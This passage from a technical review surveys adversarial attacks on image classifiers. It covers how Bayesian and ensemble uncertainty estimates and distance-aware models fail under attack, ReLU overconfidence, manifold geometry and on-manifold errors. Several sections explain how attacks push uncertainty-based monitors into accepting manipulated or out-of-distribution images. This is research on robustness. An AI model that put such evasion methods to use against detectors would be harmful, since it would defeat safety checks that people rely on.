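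Averaging several dropout networks trained from different starting weights closed some of the gaps. On MNIST, a group of four reduced the success rate of the momentum attack from 91% to 79% at a limit of 0.175, so most of the attacks still succeeded. On photographs of cats and dogs, a group of five raised the AUC for detecting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77.

### Re-tests of Bayesian networks

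*Attacking Bayes* identifies three errors in the code for Smith and Gal's experiment on cats and dogs:

- The program processed ordinary, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, and the network's normalisation layers used statistics from each batch. The detector could therefore pick up which group an image belonged to.
- The program cut the pixel values of noisy images to between 0 and 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. The noisy images became nearly identical and had very low mutual information, which made them easy to tell apart from the adversarial ones.
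- The attack applied the softmax function twice, which weakened it.

With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

Two other papers had reported that a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a multi-step attack. The attacks used the average of the individual networks' gradients instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction, and numerical problems turned many of those gradients into zeros. After corrections, accuracy under attack was 2.2%. The researchers accept one paper's theory that gradients vanish on the data manifold in the limit of infinite data, but they argue that it doesn't explain the reported results.

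They then trained new networks with four Bayesian methods and attacked the averaged prediction, changing each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 99.3% to 1.1% with an ordinary network.

A Bayesian network that gives wrong answers could still be useful if it were uncertain about them. To test this, the researchers mixed equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If every attacked image is misclassified, random rejection scores 50, a perfect detector scores about 85, and a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first scores about 15. The paper gives the last two limits as 87.5 and 12.5, but that assumes accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The last two columns use images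 of clothing instead of attacked digits, so every answer on them is wrong.

| Method | One-step attack on label | 40-step attack on label | Attack on label, then uncertainty | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Variational inference over weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
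| Variational inference over functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

All four methods detected the one-step attack well, which helps explain the optimistic conclusions of early studies that relied on it. Some scores are above 85 because the networks still classified some of the attacked images correctly. The 40-step attack made the three approximate methods perform much worse than random, even though it targeted only the label. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo remained somewhat better than random on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 48 against the 40-step attack and 41 when the attack also targeted uncertainty.

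The clothing results are the most direct evidence on the claim that models are uncertain off the manifold. All four networks were trained on digits and rejected unaltered clothing almost perfectly. When the attack slightly altered the clothing images to lower the networks' uncertainty, all four scores fell below 50. A slightly altered shirt is no closer to being a handwritten digit, so distance from the manifold doesn't by itself keep uncertainty high. In their similar attack, Arce and colleagues found it harder to lower entropy on images of letters than to raise it on digits.

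These results don't refute Gal and Smith's theorem, which applies only to models that meet its conditions, and *Attacking Bayes* didn't repeat the experiments on Manifold MNIST. Its Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the run kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100, so it may have covered only part of the posterior. Better inference was associated with better detection of the multi-step attacks, as the theory would predict. But the researchers couldn't test whether this holds for larger networks, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes too much computation at that scale.

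A confident error on any input shows that a model fails at least one of the two conditions. In the re-tests, the attacks could change every pixel, including background pixels that are always zero in real digits, so most of the altered images were probably off the manifold. The failures are therefore mainly evidence against the assumption that uncertainty rises off the manifold. An attacker who must stay on the manifold could succeed only if the other condition failed, and pixel attacks like these can't show whether it does.

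## Whether real networks are uncertain off the manifold

Gal and Smith's theorem assumes that a model is uncertain about everything except inputs close to real data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it only pushes a network towards correct, confident answers on the training data. Its behaviour elsewhere depends on its design and random starting weights, and an attacker can choose which inputs to try.

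### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings such a network's confidence as close to 1 as you like.

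The proof relies on the network being linear in pieces. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network is a single linear formula. It therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own formula. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so after a finite number of crossings it stays in one region for good. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

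$$z_k(\alpha x)-z_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j)$$

where the vectors $v$ and the constants $a$ are fixed. For the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$, the gap over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its probability tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie exactly, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling slows the growth of the gap but doesn't change the limit.

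The theorem applies to a single network. In an ensemble, every member becomes certain, but different members may predict different classes. If three of five members predict one class and two predict another, the average confidence tends to 0.6 and the mutual information to 0.67 nats, so a monitor could still reject the input.

Pixel values also have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. To test confidence within the allowed range, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then reduced every value above the maximum to the maximum. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. On each of the four datasets they tried, the network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the reduced images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up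 at the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network was confidently classifying nearly white images with scattered darker specks.

In a second test, they started from blurred noise and searched within 0.3 of it at every pixel for the image that gave the highest confidence. The altered noise still looked nothing like the training data. Average confidence ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 before the search and was 1.000 on all four datasets afterwards, higher than the networks' average confidence in ordinary test images. The AUC for separating the altered noise from test images by confidence was at most 0.035, which means the noise almost always received higher confidence than a real image.

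### Directions that the training data leave open

The codimension of a manifold is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the manifold. If CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, lay on a 20-dimensional manifold, its codimension would be 3,052. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that high codimension is a major reason adversarial examples are so common. To resist small perturbations, a classifier has to be right at every point within some distance $\delta$ of the manifold. In this example, those points form a 3,072-dimensional tube around the 20-dimensional manifold.

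They calculate how little of this tube lies close to the training data. Suppose that the manifold is flat, with dimension $k$ in a space of dimension $d$, and that the training points form a grid just dense enough for balls of radius $\delta$ around them to cover the whole manifold. The share of the tube inside those balls is at most

$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)^{k}$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. For a line in a plane, the bound is 79%. For a 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, it is about one part in $10^{20}$. A classifier could therefore be right within $\delta$ of every training point, and so on the whole manifold, while its answers in nearly all of the tube remained unconstrained.

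A linear classifier shows how confident errors can arise off the manifold. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If those inputs all lie in a subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on real data, but it changes the output when an input moves off the subspace, and it can make the classifier more confident as the input moves further from the data. Real networks aren't linear, and some training methods shrink unused weights, so this picture is simplified.

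A classifier can avoid such errors even in high codimension. One that copies the label of the nearest training point gives the same answer when an input moves straight off a flat manifold, because the same training point stays nearest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this classifier with a learner guaranteed to be right only in balls around its training points. In one flat example, that learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as much data to be right in the whole tube, or 1,024 times as much for $k=20$.

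### The dimension of the confident region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with confidence above 0.9. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample from it, they started with random noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until confidence passed the threshold. They then measured the samples' participation ratio:

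$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions.

| Network | Values per image | Confident region | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
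| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The ImageNet experiment used a confidence threshold of 0.8. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its internal representations of an image and a text prompt, and required a value of at least 0.6. Natural images reach only about 0.3 for a prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. The images that passed the threshold looked like noise. The confident regions for a prompt of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom" had statistically indistinguishable dimensions, which suggests that the dimension depends on how the image encoder works rather than on what the prompt means.

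These dimensions are participation ratios, which measure how evenly the samples spread over the directions of input space. The confident region of any continuous classifier has the full dimension of that space, because a small enough change in any direction keeps confidence above 0.9. The starting noise is already spread evenly, so the ratio will be close to its maximum whenever the search ends near its starting point. A high ratio also doesn't mean that the region has a large volume. All ten CIFAR-10 classes have a ratio of about 3,060, but no image can have a confidence above 0.9 in two classes at once, so the ten regions can't each fill nearly all of image space, which is how Salvatore and colleagues describe the region for one class.

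The results do support the claim that random images lie close to the confident region, which matters more for a monitor. For standard CIFAR-10 networks, the squared distance from a random image to that region was close to zero, while the average squared distance between two random images is about 512. The distance was slightly shorter for searches that started from natural images than for those that started from noise. A confidence threshold may therefore reject most unusual images that arise by chance, but an attacker can find a nearby image that passes.

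A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem. With two classes, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the logit gap the attacker needs, which may take only a few more steps. With CLIP, a monitor that required a similarity of 0.6 would reject ordinary photographs and accept the optimised noise.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional confident regions that were further from random images. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. For a few classes with unusually low ratios, the search turned noise into recognisable images of horses, dogs or deer.

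### Lower entropy close to real photographs

A person could tell optimised noise from a photograph. But in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacks lowered CLIP's entropy on most datasets while changing no pixel value by more than 1/255, which is too little for a person to tell the altered images from the originals. CLIP's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 64% on unaltered images to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.5% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

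All three attacks aim to change the label, so the fall in entropy was only a side effect, but CLIP's design probably makes the fall larger. The model divides cosine similarities by a small temperature, such as 0.01, before applying softmax. At that temperature, a lead of 0.05 in similarity becomes a gap of 5 between the logits, which gives the leading of two competing labels a probability of 0.993. A small movement of the image's representation is then enough to turn an uncertain answer into a nearly certain one.

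### Models whose uncertainty grows with distance

Some models do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function network places a bump at each training point $x_l$ and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the bumps:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_l\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

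$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=100$, a distance of 2.64 guarantees that every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11. Even if $A$ is a million, a distance of 4.02 is enough. No attacker can make this network confident without bringing the input closer to a training point.

Newer methods measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels. For example, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures distance to the nearest class centre. Another example, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much the network's layers can stretch distances and puts a Gaussian process on top of those layers.

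*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) compared DUQ and SNGP with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and SWAG, which approximates the posterior from the weights that training passes through. On a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking half-moons, only DUQ and SNGP were uncertain everywhere away from the data. The other four methods missed many of the out-of-distribution points.

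But features can be close together even when the images are far apart. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether an attacker can exploit this. They showed printed letters to models trained on handwritten digits, and photographs of house numbers to models trained on CIFAR-10. No answer could be right, so a monitor should have rejected every image. The attack raised the probability of the label that the model already favoured, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 for the letters and 0.016 for the house numbers. The table gives the percentage of images that the monitor would reject because the model's confidence was below 0.9. DUE is another method that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process.

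| Method | Letters, unaltered | Letters, attacked | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 39 or 43 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the three distance-based methods rejected far more images than the ensemble did before the attack, so their uncertainty does respond to unfamiliar inputs. Under attack, SNGP accepted nearly every house number and DUE accepted nearly every letter. DUQ performed best overall at these limits, but when the limit rose to 0.063, it rejected only 4% of the house numbers, while DUE still rejected 82%. Zeng and colleagues report two different values for the ensemble on attacked house numbers.

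The ensemble's results aren't comparable with the others because the attack on it used one step, while the attacks on the other methods used ten. With a limit of 0.063, the ensemble rejected 76% of the attacked house numbers, more than the 53% it rejected without an attack. A good search can't do worse with a larger limit, since all the smaller changes are still available, so the single step probably overshot. The percentages also cover only unfamiliar images, so a monitor that rejected every image would get a perfect score.

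Arce and colleagues needed a much smaller change in their experiment on digits and letters, with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over the image. This nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. They also mixed equal numbers of the two and kept only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, these were mostly digits, so accuracy was high, but under attack accuracy fell sharply whatever share they kept. The network had only two layers of ten units. The attack also raised the entropy of the digits, so an attacker who can change only the letters would probably do less damage.

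### Ensembles and the geometry of the data

The half-moons fill a region of the plane, so there are no directions off their manifold. Penrod and colleagues also tested clusters of points along a line in a plane. The members of a deep ensemble separated these clusters with very different boundaries, which agreed near the data but spread apart away from the line, so the ensemble was uncertain in every direction off the manifold. Dropout, SWAG and the Bayesian network showed a similar but weaker pattern, and their results could vary greatly between training runs. In the handwritten-digit experiments, all six methods were more uncertain about images of clothing than about digits. Penrod and colleagues conclude that when data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, detecting out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs by their uncertainty is "generally assured".

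This may still be consistent with the attack results, because none of their attacks was designed to lower uncertainty. They attacked a substitute network on digits to change its predicted labels, and they shifted the points on the line by random amounts.

Suppose an ensemble has five linear classifiers with independent leftover weights of equal length in 3,052 directions off the manifold, and the best adversarial perturbation of a given size against any one member widens its logit gap by 10. A random perturbation of that size changes each member's gap by only about 0.2, some up and some down, so larger random perturbations make the members disagree. But the five leftover weight vectors are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so a perturbation of the same size along their sum widens every gap by about $10/\sqrt5=4.5$. This takes each member from a confidence of 0.5 to 0.99 in the same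 class. High codimension can therefore make an ensemble uncertain about random inputs off the manifold while still leaving an attacker directions in which all its members become confident together.

Penrod and colleagues also shifted points along the line, which kept the points on the manifold. All six methods were similarly vulnerable to these shifts. But a large enough shift can move a point into a cluster of the other class, where the new label may be correct, so this experiment doesn't show that the models make errors on the manifold.

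## Whether classifiers make errors on the manifold

Any classifier that makes test errors makes errors on the manifold, because a misclassified test photograph is still a real photograph. The argument for uncertainty monitors begins with a narrower claim, that an attacker who starts from a correctly classified input must leave the manifold to cause an error. Four studies test this claim, three of them on data whose manifold the researchers knew exactly.

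### Two concentric spheres

The spheres experiment that Gal and Smith replied to comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew points in 500 dimensions from two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point is on. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points.

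They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away on average. That is less than the 0.3 gap between the spheres, and far less than the distance between random points on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

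These errors are a problem for typicality monitors too. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so a misclassified point has exactly the same density as a correctly classified one on the same sphere, and even a perfect density estimate couldn't separate them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be close if they exist in any number. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Whatever the model, $d$ can be at most about

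$$d_{\max}\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10.

The proof uses the known result that, of all the regions covering a given share of a sphere, a cap around one pole is the furthest from the other points on average. A cap therefore gives the largest possible $d$. In high dimensions, even a cap is close to nearly every point on the sphere. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so almost all points lie near the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, and a typical point has to move about that far to enter it.

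The maximum average distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. For it to rise from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1% to less than two in a million. The main network made no errors on 10 million test points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate, the nearest error could be up to 0.22 away on average. The measured distance was slightly less, at 0.18, and the true distance may be smaller because gradient descent doesn't always find the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more networks with three designs, and in all of them the distance stayed close to the maximum for their error rate.

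One of these designs shows how a network can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors everywhere. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right on both spheres if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point gives all of them similar weight, and the values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can turn the point towards the axes whose coefficients are above 1, which brings the average above 1 and makes the network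 choose the wrong sphere.

With 50 million training points, the same design learned 500 correct coefficients and made no errors. Errors on the manifold are therefore avoidable, at least with a design that suits the problem and plenty of data. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct coefficients and continued training it, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which can keep falling while the loss in the worst case rises.

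The theorem depends on the shape of the sphere and doesn't explain errors on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. Any pixel can change in these measurements, so most of the nearest errors are probably off the manifold. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves more general limits on robustness, which also apply to every classifier, for data that come from a smooth generative model. These limits depend on how smooth the generator is and how many dimensions its latent space has.

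### Letters and clothing

Stutz and colleagues tested both halves of the claim on images, starting with ordinary pixel attacks on small convolutional networks, limited to a change of 0.3 per pixel. For each successful adversarial example, they looked for the closest point on the manifold. For the FONTS letters, whose manifold is known exactly, this point was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack left the manifold almost at a right angle. They got the same result on handwritten characters from EMNIST, using a cruder nearest-neighbour approximation of the manifold.

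A right angle is not very surprising, because in 784 dimensions a random direction makes an angle of about 85 degrees with a six-dimensional surface. The result does show that pixel attacks don't favour the few directions that would keep them on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues explain that if a network has learned its task well, the loss is close to zero at every real image near the starting point, so it doesn't change along the manifold. The gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase, must then be perpendicular to the manifold. This argument applies only near the starting image, and the loss can still rise further along the manifold.

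A search restricted to the manifold, which changed each value of the latent code by up to 0.3, also found errors. On FONTS, the successful attacks rotated, sheared or shifted a letter. With learned decoders, they removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than those from pixel attacks and usually required a larger change to the image.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, both test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. The relationship was clear for FONTS and EMNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoders were less accurate. It also held for other network designs and attacks. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed with test error unless the network had adversarial training. For one simple design, it stayed near 100% regardless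 of test error.

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that the data distribution could produce, so it is an ordinary test error found by searching. Training results support this view. On FONTS, adding on-manifold adversarial examples to the training set lowered test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Networks trained on pixel attacks instead needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

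In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, fewer attacks succeeded when the network made fewer test errors. This conclusion can mislead, because the network trained on the spheres had an error rate too small to measure, yet a search still found errors near typical points.

### Curves that may cross themselves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces a dataset called Squiggles, designed to avoid the limited training data and uncertain true labels of earlier work. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier has to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent code of 1,200 numbers into 100 points, joins them with straight lines, checks for a crossing and draws the image. The program can therefore produce unlimited data and recompute the true label after any change to the latent code.

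A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, reached 98.75% accuracy. A network trained on about 2 million images reached 97.95%, and one trained on about 33,000 reached 89.35%.

A pixel attack with a Euclidean norm of 0.15, or about 0.0025 per pixel, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The attack on the latent code used nine sizes from 0.019 to 4.8, and an answer counted as wrong only if it disagreed with the recomputed label. The most damaging size, 0.075, cut accuracy only to 94.8%.

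Larger latent attacks reduced accuracy less because they changed the true label more often and sometimes turned a curve that was hard to classify into an easy one. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's loss without trying to preserve the true label, so it sometimes produced images whose true label had changed and which the classifier labeled correctly. A search that avoided label changes might find more errors, so 94.8% is best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack on the manifold.

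Kindermans and Staats also measured how hard the remaining errors were. They changed each image's code until the true label flipped, and used the smallest such change to estimate the distance to the true boundary between the classes. To avoid repeating the network's mistakes, they followed the gradient of a second network, trained on curves from a different formula. About 6% of ordinary images were within 0.019 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network got wrong without an attack. Errors from the latent attack fell between these two groups, and many looked ambiguous, such as two strands that almost touch. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than ordinary images, and many were obvious mistakes.

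On larger images (120 by 120 pixels), accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. The unprotected network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks, which we would expect if the extra pixels mostly add directions off the manifold.

In another test, they added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel. Accuracy on the smaller images under the same pixel attack as before rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. But the attack still did much more damage than random noise of the same size, even though both kinds of image were equally likely under the inflated distribution. Training on data from a region therefore made errors there rarer but did not eliminate them.

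### Photographs and learned manifolds

Xiao and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that attacks on the manifold are more powerful than ordinary ones. They compared pixel attacks with attacks on a generator's latent code, on networks trained in three ways. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent under multi-step attacks.

| Data | Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
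|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | With pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | With latent attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | With pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | With latent attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | With pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
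| ImageNet | With latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |

On CIFAR-10, a network with standard adversarial training was 50.18% accurate under the pixel attack but only 8.51% accurate under the latent attack. In all three datasets, training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other.

Their explanation is that the data vary much less in some directions than in others. When pixel changes are limited to a small size, the most damaging perturbations point off the manifold, so adversarial training rarely includes any others. They support this with theorems about normally distributed data, for which the loss from an ordinary attack becomes infinite in directions where the data don't vary. But the loss in these theorems measures how improbable the input is under the fitted distribution, so a high loss doesn't imply a wrong label.

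The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about real photographs. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues concede that the generator isn't good enough for this dataset and that a small change to the latent code produces a blurred image. They don't report accuracy on unattacked images reproduced by the generator, so some of the fall to 8.51% may come from the blur alone. The two attacks also had unrelated limits. The latent attack could change each image by any amount the generator allowed, while the pixel attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

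On MNIST, the latent attack could change the code by up to 1, compared with 0.3 per value in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. A change that large might alter the true label. But the network trained with latent attacks still gave the original label for 96.78% of the attacked digits, so the images must have contained enough information to recover it. That information may have been a trace left by the generator rather than a shape a person would recognise.

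The ImageNet rows avoid the problem of blur. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* built their dataset by replacing each photograph with the closest image found among StyleGAN's outputs, so an attack of size zero changes nothing. A latent attack with a limit of 0.02 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26%. This is the strongest evidence in the table that search on a manifold of realistic images can find many errors, but it assumes that such a small change to the latent code preserves the label, and the results don't include a check of this.

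Xiao and colleagues also tested their flat approximation of the manifold. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions in which the images vary most reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%, and unrestricted attacks reduced it to about 5%. The results for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Restricted attacks reduced its accuracy to between 58% and 67%, but its reported accuracy under an unrestricted attack is 73.22%, even though an unrestricted attack of the same size should lower accuracy at least as much.

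### Classes that overlap along the manifold

A classifier can make errors off the manifold because the classes can't be fully separated on it. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a few insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. To classify every animal correctly, a model also has to use a feature that varies little, such as whether the animal has a beak. The paper calls high-variance features on-manifold and low-variance features off-manifold, which is looser than the usual definition.

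Gradient descent learns low-variance features much more slowly than high-variance ones. Its steps must be small to stay stable in the high-variance directions, which slows progress in the low-variance directions. For logistic regression and a simple two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. If wing length has ten times the standard deviation of the beak feature, the beak feature takes on the order of 100 times as many steps to learn.

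When the classes overlap only slightly, wing length alone brings the loss close to its minimum, so training appears to have finished. The boundary may separate all the data correctly, but it passes so close to them in the low-variance direction that a small perturbation can cross it. If the classes don't overlap along the manifold, the model can rely on the features it learns quickly and doesn't have this weakness. The theory therefore explains why overlap on the manifold causes errors off it, but doesn't show that a classifier makes errors on the manifold.

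To test the theory, Haldar and colleagues trained networks for much longer than usual, without adversarial examples. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also used an optimiser that adjusts its step size to each direction. Accuracy under a pixel attack kept rising long after test accuracy had levelled off. It reached about 80% on MNIST with pixel changes limited to 0.3 and about 60% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, which is higher than adversarial training usually achieves. These figures may be far too high, because they come from projected gradient descent alone, and a network trained until its loss is almost zero can have gradients too small for this attack to follow. *Attacking Bayes* re-tested Bayesian networks that had a similar problem. Networks with batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, showed no improvement.

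More recent measurements mostly concern unrestricted attacks. *GeoDetect* (2026) finds that attacks on models such as CLIP move an image's internal representation off the manifold of ordinary representations. In its theoretical model, the best attack multiplies the component of the representation along each direction by $\lambda/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of ordinary representations in that direction and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This shrinks the components along high-variance directions the most, so low-variance directions make up a larger share of what remains. Experiments on photographs showed this shift. The result agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, though here the manifold consists of representations rather than images.

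*NatADiff* (2025) studies something closer to errors on the manifold. It steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet, to imitate photographs that classifiers get wrong without any attack. Researchers believe classifiers make many of these errors because they rely on context, such as the background, instead of the object. *NatADiff* checks where the generated images fall by mapping them with the internal features of the same ResNet-50 that guided the attack. This map can show that the classifier places an image between two classes, but not that the image is realistic or that its label is unambiguous.

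### Why the results differ

The four main studies seem to disagree about how easily an attacker can find errors on the manifold, but they tested very different conditions.

| Study | Manifold | Training examples | True label after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | Exact | 50 million | Fixed by the radius | Errors near typical points |
| Stutz and colleagues, FONTS | Exact | 250 to 40,000 | Assumed from the generator | Fewer errors as test error falls |
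| Kindermans and Staats, Squiggles | Exact | 66 million | Recomputed | Accuracy falls from 98.75% to 94.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Learned | 50,000 | Assumed from the generator | Accuracy falls from 80.72% to 8.51% |

Differences in the quality of the manifold probably explain much of the contrast between Squiggles and CIFAR-10. A learned generator adds errors, such as blur, that the attack can exploit. Stutz and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale, with the link between test error and attack success weakening when the decoders got worse.

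The amount of training data also matters. The Squiggles network saw over a thousand times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, for a simpler task. Stutz and colleagues' results suggest that the latent attack would have succeeded more often on a network with less training data. For ordinary perturbations, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In the paper's experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in how robust a network became.

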